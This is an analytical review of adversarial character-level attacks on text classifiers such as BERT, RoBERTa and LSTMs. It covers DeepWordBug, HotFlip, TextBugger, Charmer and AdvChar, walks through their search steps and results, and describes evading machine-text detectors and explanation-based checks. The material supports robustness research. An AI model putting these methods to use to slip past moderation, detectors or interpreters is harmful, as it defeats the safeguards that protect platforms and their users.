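If misspellings only removed information, they could lower accuracy on Yelp Polarity to 50% but no further. In the extreme case, all altered reviews would look the same to the classifier. Half the reviews are positive and half are negative, so it would be right half the time, whether it guessed at random or always gave the same answer.

The LSTM classifies 34.5% of the reviews correctly, so reversing all its answers would make 65.5% of them correct. Its answers still depend on whether a review is really positive or negative, but in the wrong direction.

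This happens because the attack targets evidence for the correct label. In the positive review "lovely food, kind staff, slow kitchen", "lovely" and "kind" support the correct label and "slow" counts against it. If an attacker misspelt every word, a word-level model would have almost no evidence to use. DeepWordBug instead tries to rank words by how much they raise the correct label's score, so it should misspell "lovely" and "kind" first. The only clear evidence left is then "slow", which supports the negative label. In a negative review, the same procedure removes the complaints and leaves the praise.

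The attack can reverse the classifier's predictions only in texts with more words than the budget lets it misspell. In a review of 30 words or fewer, it misspells every word, including those that would have misled the classifier. The low accuracy on Yelp Polarity must therefore come mostly from longer reviews, which are the majority (the median is 101 words).

A breakdown by label supports this explanation. When Gao and colleagues attacked the LSTM on a sentiment task using the Combined score, accuracy fell to 20% on negative texts but only to 60% on positive ones. A bias towards answering "positive" could explain the gap between these figures, but not why they add up to only 80%. A classifier that ignored the text and answered "positive" with probability p would be right on a share p of the positive texts and 1 − p of the negative ones, so its two accuracies would add up to 100% whatever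 its bias.

With five or ten labels, comparing accuracy with chance doesn't show whether an attack removed the evidence for the right label or made the model favor a wrong one. An accuracy of 26.5% on Yahoo could come from a model that is unsure about every text, or from one that still classifies about a quarter of them correctly and is confident in a wrong topic for the rest. Gao and colleagues found that on every dataset, at least half of the adversarial examples received a score for the wrong label that was 0.2 or more above chance, which means at least 0.3 on Yahoo, 0.4 on Yelp Full and 0.7 on Yelp Polarity. The model was therefore often confident in its wrong answers on Yelp Polarity. A score of 0.3 among ten topics shows much less confidence, so the model may often have been uncertain on Yahoo. On the Enron emails, 90% of the successful examples received a score above 0.9 for the wrong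 label.

### Thirty edits as a share of the text

Against the word-level LSTM, 30 substitutions alter 30 words. At mean length, that is 35% of the words in a Yahoo text and 23% of those in a Yelp review. A few long texts raise the means, so at the median length the share is higher, at 53% on Yahoo, 31% on Yelp Full and 30% on Yelp Polarity. The attack was therefore heavy, and it misspelt more than half of the words in half of the Yahoo texts.

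For the CNN, 30 edits alter 30 characters, or about 5% of a Yahoo text of average length and 4% of an average-length Yelp review. If each altered character is in a different word, a reader sees as many misspellings as in the attack on the LSTM, despite the smaller percentage.

The character percentages are also less certain than the word percentages. Gao and colleagues give a mean length of 603 characters and 40.6 words for AG's News, or almost 15 characters per word. English text averages five or six, counting the space, so the AG's News length is almost certainly wrong. The same calculation gives 7.3 characters per word for Yahoo, which is a little high, and 5.3 for Yelp, which is plausible.

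### Smaller budgets

Gao and colleagues plotted accuracy on each dataset for budgets of up to 30 edits. Accuracy falls as the budget grows, and they report that even 5 edits produce many texts that evade the classifier. In a text of average length, five misspelt words are 6% of the words for Yahoo and 4% for Yelp. "Many" is vague, and the detailed comparison of scores uses only the budget of 30.

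An earlier workshop version of the study gives exact figures for a lower budget on similar data. It used IMDB film reviews, which are longer than Yelp reviews and average 216 words, and let the attack misspell up to 20 words, or 9% of an average review. A bidirectional LSTM's accuracy fell from 86.7% on the unaltered reviews to 33.2% with Temporal Tail and 25.8% with the Combined score. Accuracy can therefore fall far below 50% even when the attack alters less than a quarter of the text. The film-review classifier was less accurate than the Yelp classifier on unaltered text, which may have made it easier to fool.

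*Elephant in the Room* (2020) tested whole-word replacement attacks on two sets of Yelp reviews. One attack, HotFlip, uses the model's gradient to choose a replacement. When HotFlip could change only one word, the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM fell by about 4%, to roughly 90%, and that of a CNN fell by about 13%, to roughly 80%. On film reviews from another dataset, changing one word lowered accuracy to 30.1%.

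*Elephant in the Room* attributes part of this difference to vocabulary. Restaurant reviews tend to use blunt words such as "awesome" and "awful", while film reviews are more descriptive and ambiguous. A review with several blunt words of the same sentiment still has clear evidence after losing one of them. This would explain why an attack on Yelp needs more edits than one on film reviews, and it suggests that results with a budget of 30 are a poor guide to how a Yelp classifier would perform with two or three misspellings. A single misspelling would probably do less damage than the figures for HotFlip suggest, because HotFlip can insert any word, while a misspelling usually gives an LSTM only the unknown token.

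### The random baseline

Gao and colleagues also ran the attack on randomly chosen words to test whether the ranking of words matters. On the LSTM, random choice lowered accuracy only from 73.4% to 65.7% on Yahoo, from 64.7% to 60.9% on Yelp Full and from 95.9% to 95.4% on Yelp Polarity. They concluded that random edits have little effect and that the scores therefore identify the words important to the classification.

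The AG's News result looks even odder when compared with the other datasets. The table lists all eight datasets in order of the share of words an attack could edit within the edit-distance limit.

| Dataset | Words that 30 edits could reach in a mean text | Before | After random edits | Relative decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 1.3% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 55% | 98.7% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
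| Amazon Full | 36% | 62.0% | 61.1% | 1.5% |
| Amazon Polarity | 36% | 95.5% | 93.9% | 1.6% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 35% | 73.4% | 65.7% | 10.5% |
| Yelp Polarity | 23% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Yelp Full | 23% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 5.9% |
| Enron spam | 16% | 96.4% | 67.8% | 29.7% |

If the baseline had misspelt 30 words in each text, accuracy should tend to fall most near the top of the table. Instead, the largest decrease is at the bottom and one of the smallest is at the top. The Enron result has a separate explanation, which is that the unknown token is associated with spam. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the rest, but probably not the result on AG's News.

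One possible cause is padding. Neural networks usually process texts in batches of equal length, so programs fill shorter texts with blank tokens. If the random baseline picked its targets from the padded text, most of its edits would fall on blanks. With texts padded to 500 tokens, for example, 30 random picks would hit an average of 2.4 words in an AG's News item and 7.8 in a Yelp review. The baseline would then alter 6% of the real words in every dataset, which would explain why the damage doesn't follow the order of the table.

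The README of the released code doesn't settle the question. Gao and colleagues describe the baseline as one that "randomly selects tokens as targets", and a blank may or may not count as a token. The code still includes the random baseline, so counting the words that baseline changes would give the answer for the released version. That version may differ from the one behind the published figures, since it needs a newer release of PyTorch than the experiments used.

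The character-level results also cast doubt on the word-level baseline. Thirty random character edits lowered the CNN's accuracy from 71.0% to 52.2% on Yahoo and from 90.0% to 82.4% on AG's News. Random edits lowered the LSTM's accuracy less, even though a misspelling hides the whole word from the LSTM and leaves most of its letters visible to the CNN. A real difference between the models could explain this, but so could a word-level baseline that altered too few words.

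It is unknown how much of the fall in accuracy on Yahoo and Yelp an attacker could cause by misspelling words at random. This uncertainty doesn't affect the accuracies under the four scores.

### The gradient baseline and a misprint

The second baseline has access to the model's parameters. It ranks tokens by gradient size and then misspells them as DeepWordBug does. Against the LSTM, it left accuracy at 50.0% on Yahoo, 53.2% on Yelp Full and 88.4% on Yelp Polarity, so it was weaker than the attacks using any of the four black-box scores. Against the CNN, it left accuracy at 43.5%, 45.7% and 84.8%, so it was stronger than the attack using Temporal Head but weaker than those using the other three scores.

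It may seem odd that an attacker with more information does worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gradient is a poor measure of a token's importance. Their workshop version contains a formula that shows what the baseline leaves out. If an edit changes the embedding of word i from xᵢ to xᵢ′, the change in the classifier's score F is approximately

(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) · ∇F,

where ∇F is the gradient with respect to that embedding. The estimate depends on the direction of the change as well as the size of the gradient. A ranking by size alone can't tell a word that supports the correct label from one that opposes it, and misspelling an opposing word helps the classifier. Even the full formula is accurate only for small changes, and a jump from "awful" to the unknown token isn't small. The baseline is thus a weak use of the gradient, and its results don't show that black-box attacks are better than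 white-box attacks in general.

One gradient result also contains an error. For the LSTM on AG's News, Gao and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 90.5% to 48.5%, and they give the relative decrease as 10.13%. The correct decrease for those accuracies is 46.4%. A decrease of 10.13% would have left an accuracy of 81.3%. The next row, for Amazon Full, also has a decrease of 10.13%, which is correct for the accuracies in that row. Someone most likely copied the number into the wrong row, but the accuracy of 48.5% could also be the mistake.

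Gao and colleagues' mean decrease of 16.46% for the gradient baseline is the average of the eight printed decreases, including the doubtful one. If 48.5% is correct, the mean should be 21.0%. All four black-box scores would still outperform the gradient baseline on AG's News, but by less than the printed decrease implies. The printed decreases for Yahoo and Yelp all match their accuracies, apart from rounding.

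### Topic classifiers are not detectors

The 2018 models sort texts by topic or opinion. Misspellings can also defeat detectors of machine-written text, which classify texts as "human" or "machine". *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) describes an experiment by Wolff on a detector built from RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. The detector caught 97.44% of machine-written texts before any changes, 22.68% after Wolff misspelt some of the words, and 0.26% after he replaced characters with lookalikes.

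These percentages measure recall, the share of machine-written texts that the detector detects, and the texts were not Yahoo questions or Yelp reviews. A fall in recall to almost zero doesn't by itself imply the reversal seen on Yelp Polarity. A detector that labeled every text "human" would have 0% recall but would be right about every human text, so its accuracies on the two kinds of text would still add up to 100%.

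*RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors, includes an attack that inserts zero-width spaces, which take up no room on the screen. The attack seems to make detectors give every text the same label, though which label varies. Other attacks worked better on some detectors than on others, and a few improved a detector's performance.

*Stumbling Blocks* (2024) tests detectors at several attack budgets, including different numbers of typos, but assumes the attacker has no access to the detector. Such an attacker can't rank words by their effect on the detector's output, so these typos are closer to Gao and colleagues' random baseline than to DeepWordBug.

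## How do later attacks find smaller and more reliable edits?

The original DeepWordBug ranks the words of a text once and then misspells them at random. Later attacks need fewer edits because they compare many candidate edits before keeping one. Charmer compares the most, and it also re-ranks the positions in the text after every edit. Against a BERT classifier of film reviews, Charmer succeeded on every text with an average of 1.5 edits, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 81% with an average of 3.7. Comparing more edits takes more queries to the classifier, so these attacks differ mainly in how they choose which edits to test.

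### Estimating every edit from one gradient

HotFlip (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) is a white-box attack on character-level classifiers. It estimates the effect of every possible substitution in a text from one run of the model and one gradient calculation.

The model receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each letter of the alphabet. The entry for the actual letter is 1 and the others are 0. Replacing letter a with letter b therefore lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If J is the loss, and x(a) and x(b) are the two entries at that position, the estimated change in the loss is

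∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a).

HotFlip picks the position and letter with the highest estimated increase in the classifier's loss. Suppose the derivative at the last letter of "mood" is −0.3 for "d" and 0.9 for "P". The estimated increase from writing "mooP" is 0.9 − (−0.3) = 1.2. One gradient calculation gives all these derivatives, whereas testing every substitution separately would take 2,500 runs of the classifier for a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 26 letters.

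An insertion pushes the rest of the word to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a series of substitutions. To turn "team" into "txeam", it replaces e with x, a with e, m with a, and the blank after the word with m. It adds up the estimates for these four substitutions and divides by √8, or √(2N) for N substitutions. Without this division, an insertion near the start of a long word could look more effective because it shifts more letters. Deletions work the same way, except that the letters shift left. Each insertion or deletion still has a Levenshtein distance of 1.

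Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto's 100th birthday, and the classifier's answer went from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. For texts that need several edits, they used a beam search that keeps the ten best partial solutions at each step. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters in an AG's News text, but it changed 4.18% on average to get a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. When they required 90% confidence in the wrong label, it still succeeded on more than 90% of the texts. An attack that made random character changes and queried the classifier did much worse.

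HotFlip needs the model's parameters, so it can't attack an online service directly. It also needs a model whose inputs are characters. BERT and most later models read pieces of words, so they have no one-hot vector for each letter. HotFlip's estimates of an edit's effect are also approximate, because replacing a letter isn't a small change to the input. A black-box attack can measure the true effect by running the classifier on the altered text, but this takes one query per edit.

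### Ranking sentences before words

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) reduces the work of ranking words by ranking sentences first. It submits each sentence to the classifier separately, discards those that don't receive the same label as the whole text, and orders the rest by the classifier's confidence. Starting with the top-ranked sentence, it scores the words by deleting them one at a time, then alters the highest-scoring words before moving on to the next sentence.

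For a review of ten twenty-word sentences, DeepWordBug's Replace-1 ranking needs 201 queries. TextBugger needs one query for the full review, ten for the sentences and twenty for the words of the first sentence. If it then alters three words and tests five candidates for each, it uses 46 queries in total.

The method can discard the wrong sentence. In a positive review that reads "I expected to hate this film. I was wrong", a classifier might label each sentence negative on its own, even though the second sentence makes the review positive. Li and colleagues claim that the attack's computation grows more slowly than the length of the text. That is hard to reconcile with the first step, because ranking twice as many sentences takes twice as many queries.

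TextBugger's second change is to test its misspellings. For each word it generates up to five candidates and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most:

- a space inside the word ("f oolish")
- a deletion that spares the first and last letters ("folish")
- a swap of two inner letters ("fooilsh")
- a lookalike character or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish")
- a different word with a similar meaning ("silly").

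The last option means that TextBugger isn't purely a character-level attack. It also has no edit budget. Instead, the attack fails if a sentence-comparison model scores the altered text's similarity to the original at 0.8 or less, where 1 means identical.

### The 2018 tests on commercial services

Li and colleagues attacked ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial online services. On IMDB film reviews, TextBugger succeeded on 100% of texts against both Microsoft Azure and Amazon AWS. DeepWordBug succeeded on 56.3% against Azure and 68.1% against AWS. The table shows results for these two services and four others.

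| Service | Accuracy before | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words TextBugger altered | DeepWordBug time | TextBugger time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% | 182 s | 23 s |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% | 44 s | 5 s |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 691 s | 99 s |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 9.5% | 94.3% | 4.1% | 889 s | 134 s |
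| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 267 s | 33 s |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 31.1% | 65.7% | 6.1% | 586 s | 117 s |

The reviews averaged 216 words, so TextBugger altered between two and three words per review on AWS and about twelve on Azure. DeepWordBug altered 10% of the words, or about 22. In one successful attack on AWS, TextBugger put a space into "weak" and lookalike characters into "Unfortunately" and "terrible". These edits changed the service's rating of the review from 100% negative to 89% positive.

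Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to DeepWordBug's random choice of misspelling. But TextBugger could also use lookalikes and synonyms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of testing candidates. DeepWordBug's advantage in altered words didn't help it on long reviews, but it came closer to TextBugger on short ones. On a second set of film reviews, which averaged 32 words, DeepWordBug succeeded on 71.3% of texts against Azure and 69.1% against AWS, compared with 96.8% and 95.7% for TextBugger.

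These results are historical. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them in the next version.

### Ranking words by part of speech

*FastWordBug* (Goodman, Lv and Wang, 2020) ranks the words in a new text by part of speech, without querying the classifier. It first takes 200 sample texts and deletes each word in turn to find the most influential word in each text. It counts how often these words are adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and so on, and converts the counts into a weight for each part of speech. To attack a new text, it ranks the sentences as TextBugger does, then selects words whose part of speech has a high enough weight. It tests DeepWordBug's four edits on each selected word and keeps the most damaging one.

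In a comparison on IMDB reviews, all three attacks used DeepWordBug's four edits, with 10% of the words altered.

| Attack | CNN accuracy | Queries, CNN | LSTM accuracy | Queries, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | – | 78.0% | – |
| DeepWordBug | 34.0% | 608 | 48.5% | 571 |
| TextBugger | 16.5% | 552 | 25.5% | 570 |
| FastWordBug | 13.0% | 232 | 21.0% | 273 |

FastWordBug used less than half as many queries as the other two. Its accuracy lead over TextBugger is too small to rely on, because each test used only 200 texts. On AG's News, where texts are much shorter, FastWordBug saved fewer queries. Against the CNN, it used 62 and TextBugger used 70.

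The saving also depends on how many texts the attacker wants to alter. Deleting each word in turn from 200 reviews of about 200 words takes around 40,000 queries before the first attack begins. If the attacker then attacks 200 reviews, this step adds about 200 queries per review. Goodman and colleagues don't say whether their query counts include it.

The table also casts doubt on TextBugger's sentence ranking, which saved almost no queries against the LSTM, although TextBugger had been five to fifteen times faster than DeepWordBug on the commercial services. The ranking probably saves many queries only when the attack succeeds early. If altering three words in the first sentence is enough, TextBugger never has to score the words in the other sentences, but if it has to alter 10% of a long review, it scores the words in many sentences and loses most of the saving.

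Parts of speech are a crude guide to which words to edit, since "awful" and "wooden" are both adjectives but only "awful" is usually a criticism. Still, they can lead the attack to words that a person might overlook. Against the Aylien sentiment service, FastWordBug changed "not", "but", "nor" and "bad" to "nt", "bt", "nr" and "bd", and the service's rating of a review went from 61% negative to 68% positive.

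### Inserting only punctuation

An attack can also save queries by testing fewer characters. In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) changed the TextAttack version of DeepWordBug to insert only punctuation. The attack ranks words by deleting each one, then tries punctuation marks inside the highest-ranked word and keeps the insertion that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label.

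An attack that inserts a punctuation mark into a word can test every gap between letters or pick one at random. An eight-letter word has seven gaps, so trying a hyphen and an apostrophe in every gap gives fourteen candidates, while trying both in one random gap gives two. Picking a gap at random uses fewer queries but may miss the best position.

Across five datasets, the punctuation attack generally left models less accurate than DeepWordBug's usual four edits did. On film reviews with BERT, Formento and colleagues compared four marks with letters from a to m, changing only the inserted character. Full stops lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 8.2 percentage points more than the letters did, and commas by 3.8 to 7.4 points more. Hyphens lowered it by at most 3.2 points more, and were slightly less effective than the letters b and l. Formento and colleagues still prefer hyphens and apostrophes, partly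 because these are harder for simple defences to remove.

With hyphens and apostrophes, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy on the film reviews from 83.8% to 17.4% and used 75 queries per text. TextFooler, the synonym attack, reduced it to 9.4% but used 119 queries. An attack that could choose between synonyms and punctuation reduced it to 7.6% with 105 queries. Punctuation alone was therefore weaker than synonyms alone, but it worked on some texts where synonyms had failed.

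### How Charmer searches

The most direct way to find a good edit is to try them all. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe a search by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) that tries every permitted change to a single character, keeps the most damaging one and repeats until the label changes. The search is slow on long texts because the number of candidates grows with the length of the text.

Pruthi and his co-authors limited the number of possible edits with strict rules. Their attack can't change the first or last letter of a word, alter a word of fewer than four characters, or alter the same word twice. It can use only lowercase letters, and it can replace a letter only with one of its neighbours on the keyboard.

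Charmer drops these rules and tests all characters, but only at the most promising positions. It puts a placeholder between every two characters and at both ends of the text. Every insertion, deletion or substitution then becomes a replacement at one position, as in the earlier count of possible edits. Charmer removes any remaining placeholders before it submits the text.

Each step of the attack works as follows:

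1. At every position in turn, put a test character, which is a space, and record the classifier's loss. If the position already holds a space, delete it instead.
2. Keep the 20 positions with the highest losses.
3. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet and the placeholder.
4. Keep the altered text with the highest loss.
5. If the label is wrong, stop. Otherwise, start again from step 1 with the altered text, up to the limit on the number of edits.

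For example, the one-word review "fun" has an original loss of −0.90, and its label can change once the loss reaches zero. The numbers below are invented, and ␣ stands for a space.

| Position | Holds | Text with the test character | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | placeholder | ␣fun | −0.90 |
| 2 | f | ␣un | −0.35 |
| 3 | placeholder | f␣un | −0.20 |
| 4 | u | f␣n | −0.40 |
| 5 | placeholder | fu␣n | −0.50 |
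| 6 | n | fu␣ | −0.45 |
| 7 | placeholder | fun␣ | −0.90 |

If Charmer kept only the best two positions, it would keep 3 and 2. With an alphabet of 26 letters, it would then try 27 options at each, for 54 candidates. Suppose "fqun" has the highest loss, at 0.10. The label is now wrong, so the attack stops after 7 + 54 = 61 queries. Testing every option at every position would have taken 7 × 27 = 189 queries.

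The saving grows with the length of the text. For 100 characters, Charmer needs 201 queries to rank the positions and 20 × 27 = 540 to test the options at the best 20. One step therefore takes 741 queries, compared with 5,427 to test every single-character edit.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues use larger alphabets, which contain every character that occurs in the evaluation data. SST-2, a set of short film reviews, has an alphabet of 55 characters and an average of 214 positions per text, so one step on an average text takes about 1,330 queries instead of 12,000. The longest AG News items are 844 characters long, with an alphabet of 82, and one step takes 3,349 queries instead of 140,187.

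The ranking can miss good edits, because a position might score badly with a space but very well with some other character, which Charmer would then never test there. To measure this, Abad Rocamora and colleagues limited the attack to one edit on SST-2 and varied the number of positions it kept. The attack succeeded more often as they added positions, but improved only slowly after 20. Choosing positions at random did much worse at every setting, and the ranking added only about a quarter of a second per text.

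Charmer repeats the ranking after every edit, which fixes a weakness in DeepWordBug. On "never dull and often very funny", DeepWordBug could undo a successful misspelling of "never" by also misspelling "dull". Charmer would remeasure the effect of editing "dull" once "never" was misspelt, and would then leave "dull" unchanged.

Charmer also often inserts punctuation, although it isn't programmed to prefer it. On all five datasets that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested, its most common edits against BERT inserted punctuation and symbols such as brackets, full stops, question marks and dollar signs.

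### Results on BERT and RoBERTa

The table shows attacks on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and AG News. The distance is the mean Levenshtein distance, and the time is the mean per text. Charmer-Fast is a version of Charmer that keeps only the best position at each step.

| Attack | SST-2 success | Distance | Time | AG News success | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.22 s | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.81 s |
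| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 1.75 s | 50.85% | 19.79 | 1.53 s |
| Pruthi and others | 90.94% | 2.22 | 4.86 s | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.47 s |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% | 1.74 | 0.34 s | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.12 s |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 s | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 s |

Charmer succeeded most often on both datasets and needed less than half as many edits as DeepWordBug. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues limited it to one edit, it changed BERT's prediction for 64% of the SST-2 reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

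The results on RoBERTa were similar. On SST-2, DeepWordBug succeeded on 84.27% of texts with a mean edit distance of 4.61, and Charmer succeeded on 99.51% with a mean of 1.76. On AG News, DeepWordBug succeeded on 56.81% with a mean of 11.81, and Charmer on 96.88% with a mean of 3.73.

The other three datasets contain pairs of sentences. The classifier decides, for example, whether the first implies the second, and the attack may alter only the second. Charmer succeeded on 97% to 100% of these pairs against both models, and DeepWordBug on 63% to 85%. The search by Pruthi and his co-authors was less reliable, succeeding against BERT on 62% of pairs in one dataset, 58% in another and only 18% in QNLI, where the classifier judges whether a sentence answers a question.

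TextBugger's position in the table is surprising because it easily beat DeepWordBug in 2018. One explanation is that DeepWordBug had changed since then. Its mean distance of 3.74 suggests that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the TextAttack version, which tests four misspellings for each word and stops when the label changes. In 2018, TextBugger had both of these advantages over DeepWordBug. TextBugger's similarity limit may also rule out edits that DeepWordBug can use. TextBugger did better than DeepWordBug on two of the three sentence-pair datasets and about equally well on the third, so neither attack is stronger in general.

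### What limits the comparison

The attacks in the table had different edit limits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the older attacks with their default settings, which allow the TextAttack version of DeepWordBug 30 edits. Charmer could make at most 10 edits, or 20 on AG News. This difference favoured DeepWordBug, and limiting both attacks to 10 edits would probably have widened the gap on AG News, where DeepWordBug used almost 12 edits on average.

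The other rules favoured Charmer. It can edit any character, including spaces and punctuation, while the TextAttack version of DeepWordBug can't alter stop words and can alter each word only once. Such rules have little effect on SST-2. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues made Charmer follow the rules of Pruthi and his co-authors, except the one about neighbouring keys, it still succeeded on 96.65% of reviews with an average of 1.86 edits.

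The attacks differ much more in search effort. An AG News item of 41 words has about 240 characters, so each step of Charmer takes around 2,100 queries, and an average successful attack takes almost 8,000. DeepWordBug needs about 41 queries to rank the words and four for each word it alters, or roughly 80 in total. Charmer uses about a hundred times as many queries, but in the table it takes only eleven times as long. It can send many candidates to the classifier in one batch, which is fast on the attacker's own graphics processor. On a service that charges for or limits queries, a hundredfold increase could make the attack impractical.

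Charmer-Fast better indicates what the search can achieve with less computation. It uses about 270 queries per step on an average SST-2 review, compared with 1,330 for the full version. It still succeeded on every review and took about one and a half times as long as DeepWordBug. None of these results compares the attacks at an equal number of queries.

The mean distances also cover different texts. They appear to include only successful attacks, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute one low value to the attack failing on hard examples. DeepWordBug's average on SST-2 therefore leaves out the 19% of reviews on which it failed, while Charmer's includes them. Those reviews are probably harder than the rest, so the table likely understates the difference in distance on texts where both attacks succeed.

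### Why the best single edit can be the wrong start

Charmer is a greedy search that takes the best edit available at each step without revisiting earlier choices. It can miss the best pair of edits, because two edits that have little effect separately may have a large effect together.

Suppose a positive review calls a film "lovely", "hilarious" and "funny". Edit A misspells "lovely", B misspells "hilarious" and C misspells "funny". In this invented example, the loss is −0.80 before any edits, and the label changes when the loss rises above zero.

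| Edits | Loss |
|---|---|
| A | −0.30 |
| B | −0.50 |
| C | −0.55 |
| A and B | −0.20 |
| A and C | −0.15 |
| B and C | 0.10 |

"Hilarious" and "funny" give the classifier much the same information, so misspelling one of them does little while the other remains. A greedy search chooses A first because it is the best single edit. The best second edit is then C, which leaves the loss at −0.15, so the attack fails with a budget of two, although B and C together would succeed. With a budget of three, the greedy search could still succeed by adding B, but it would report a distance of 3 when the minimum is 2.

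A beam search of width two would keep both A and B after the first step, then try adding C to B and find the successful pair. In the HotFlip experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues found greedy search less effective than beam search with the same budget, especially when the classifier had to be very confident in the wrong label. But beam search can also miss pairs. In the example, it would have failed if the beam had held only one edit, or if a fourth edit had ranked ahead of B.

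A wider beam also requires more queries. If Charmer kept ten altered texts at each step, a text of 100 characters would require about 7,400 queries instead of 741 for every step after the first. Testing all pairs of edits would take up to 30 million queries.

A better search than Charmer's could gain little on SST-2. Charmer already succeeds on every review, so only the number of edits could fall. It changes 64% of the labels with one edit. If a perfect search could change all the others with two, the mean distance would be 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 2 = 1.36, compared with Charmer's 1.47. The mean could fall further only if Charmer's choice of 20 positions had missed some successful single edits. AG News leaves more room for improvement, because Charmer needs 3.68 edits on average and fails on 1.5% of the texts.

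### Attacks that use the classifier's explanations

AdvChar, the attack in *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025), needs less information about the classifier's scores. It targets classifiers that come with an interpreter, a tool that shows how much each word contributed to a prediction. An interpreter might, for example, colour the words that made a moderation system label a comment toxic.

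DeepWordBug infers which words are important from changes in the classifier's scores, while AdvChar ranks words using the interpreter's output, converting the colours or other markings into numbers. AdvChar then replaces characters in the highest-ranked words with others that look similar. To rank the words, the attacker needs only the label and the explanation that the system displays, not class scores or gradients.

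AdvChar is also designed to keep the explanation for the altered text close to the explanation for the original text. Someone who checks the explanation for signs of manipulation would then see the usual words highlighted, even though the label had changed. DeepWordBug and Charmer do not have this constraint, so their edits may change the explanation along with the label.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested seven models with three interpreters and report that the attack altered two characters on average. Its highest success rates across combinations of model and interpreter were 79% on SST-2, 79% on AG News and 80% on Yahoo! Answers. The Yahoo! Answers result is for BERT with LIME, an interpreter that estimates each word's importance from the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The SST-2 and AG News rates are below Charmer's 98% to 100% on those datasets with BERT, but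 Charmer uses the class scores and doesn't have to preserve an explanation.

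## Why does the same attack hurt some model families more than others?

Models split text into different units, so the same misspelling changes their inputs in different ways. A word-level model loses the whole word, a character- or byte-level model loses one letter, and a subword model gets a sequence of pieces that may have been rare in its training data. This explains part of the difference between model families in published results. The attacks explain another part, because a search that suits one kind of input can miss edits that would work on another.

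### One misspelt word in five models

Suppose a review contains "the service was dreadful" and an attacker changes one letter, turning "dreadful" into "dreadfxl". How each model splits the altered word into pieces depends on its vocabulary.

| Model | Input for "dreadful" | Input for "dreadfxl" | Change to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM | dreadful | unknown token | 1 of 4 tokens replaced |
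| Character CNN | 8 characters | 8 characters | 1 of 24 tokens replaced |
| BERT | dreadful | dread + f + xl | 1 token becomes 3 |
| Large language model | dreadful | dread + fx + l | 1 token becomes 3, inside a longer prompt |
| Byte-level model | 8 bytes | 8 bytes | 1 of 24 tokens replaced |

"Dreadfxl" isn't in the LSTM's vocabulary, so the model receives the vector for the unknown token, which Gao and colleagues expect to be very different from the vector for "dreadful". The model would receive the same vector for "dxeadful" or "qqqqqqqq", so it can't use the seven unchanged letters in "dreadfxl" to identify the original word.

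Changing one letter leaves 23 of the character CNN's 24 inputs unchanged. The CNN's filters respond to short strings of letters, and a filter that responds strongly to "readful" still matches six of the seven letters after the change, so its response drops but doesn't disappear. The size of the drop depends on how much weight the filter gives the changed letter, so some single edits do far more damage than others.

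BERT is a transformer, a network in which the representation of each token draws on all the other tokens. Its tokeniser takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then repeats this with the rest. Common words are usually a single piece. "Dreadfxl" might split into "dread", "f" and "xl", and the first piece preserves most of the meaning. "Dxeadful" might split into "d", "xe", "ad" and "ful", none of which suggests the word. Both misspellings have a Levenshtein distance of 1 from "dreadful", and the LSTM cannot distinguish them, but BERT may handle the first much better than the second.

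A large language model also takes pieces of words as input. To classify text with one, a developer puts the text inside an instruction and compares the probabilities the model gives each possible label as the next token. Such a model has usually trained on far more text than BERT, including text with ordinary typing errors, so it has had more opportunity to learn what common misspellings mean.

A byte-level model has no list of words or word pieces. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter is one byte, so the edit changes only one input, as in the character CNN.

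### The gap between the LSTM and the character CNN

Gao and colleagues reported in 2018 that accuracy fell by a relative average of 68% for the LSTM and 48% for the CNN, over eight datasets and with a budget of 30 edits. The LSTM figure is for the Temporal Tail importance score and the CNN figure is for Replace-1, the most damaging score against each model.

| How the attack chose tokens | LSTM, average decrease | CNN, average decrease |
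|---|---|---|
| Temporal Tail | 68.05% | 31.79% |
| Combined | 64.38% | 30.35% |
| Replace-1 | 63.02% | 48.58% |
| Temporal Head | 44.40% | 11.05% |
| At random | 6.82% | 10.97% |

The headline comparison is reasonable for an attacker who can pick the best of the four scores for each model. A comparison of the models should use the same score for both. With Replace-1 for both, the averages are 63.0% and 48.6%, and the gap shrinks from almost 20 percentage points to 14.

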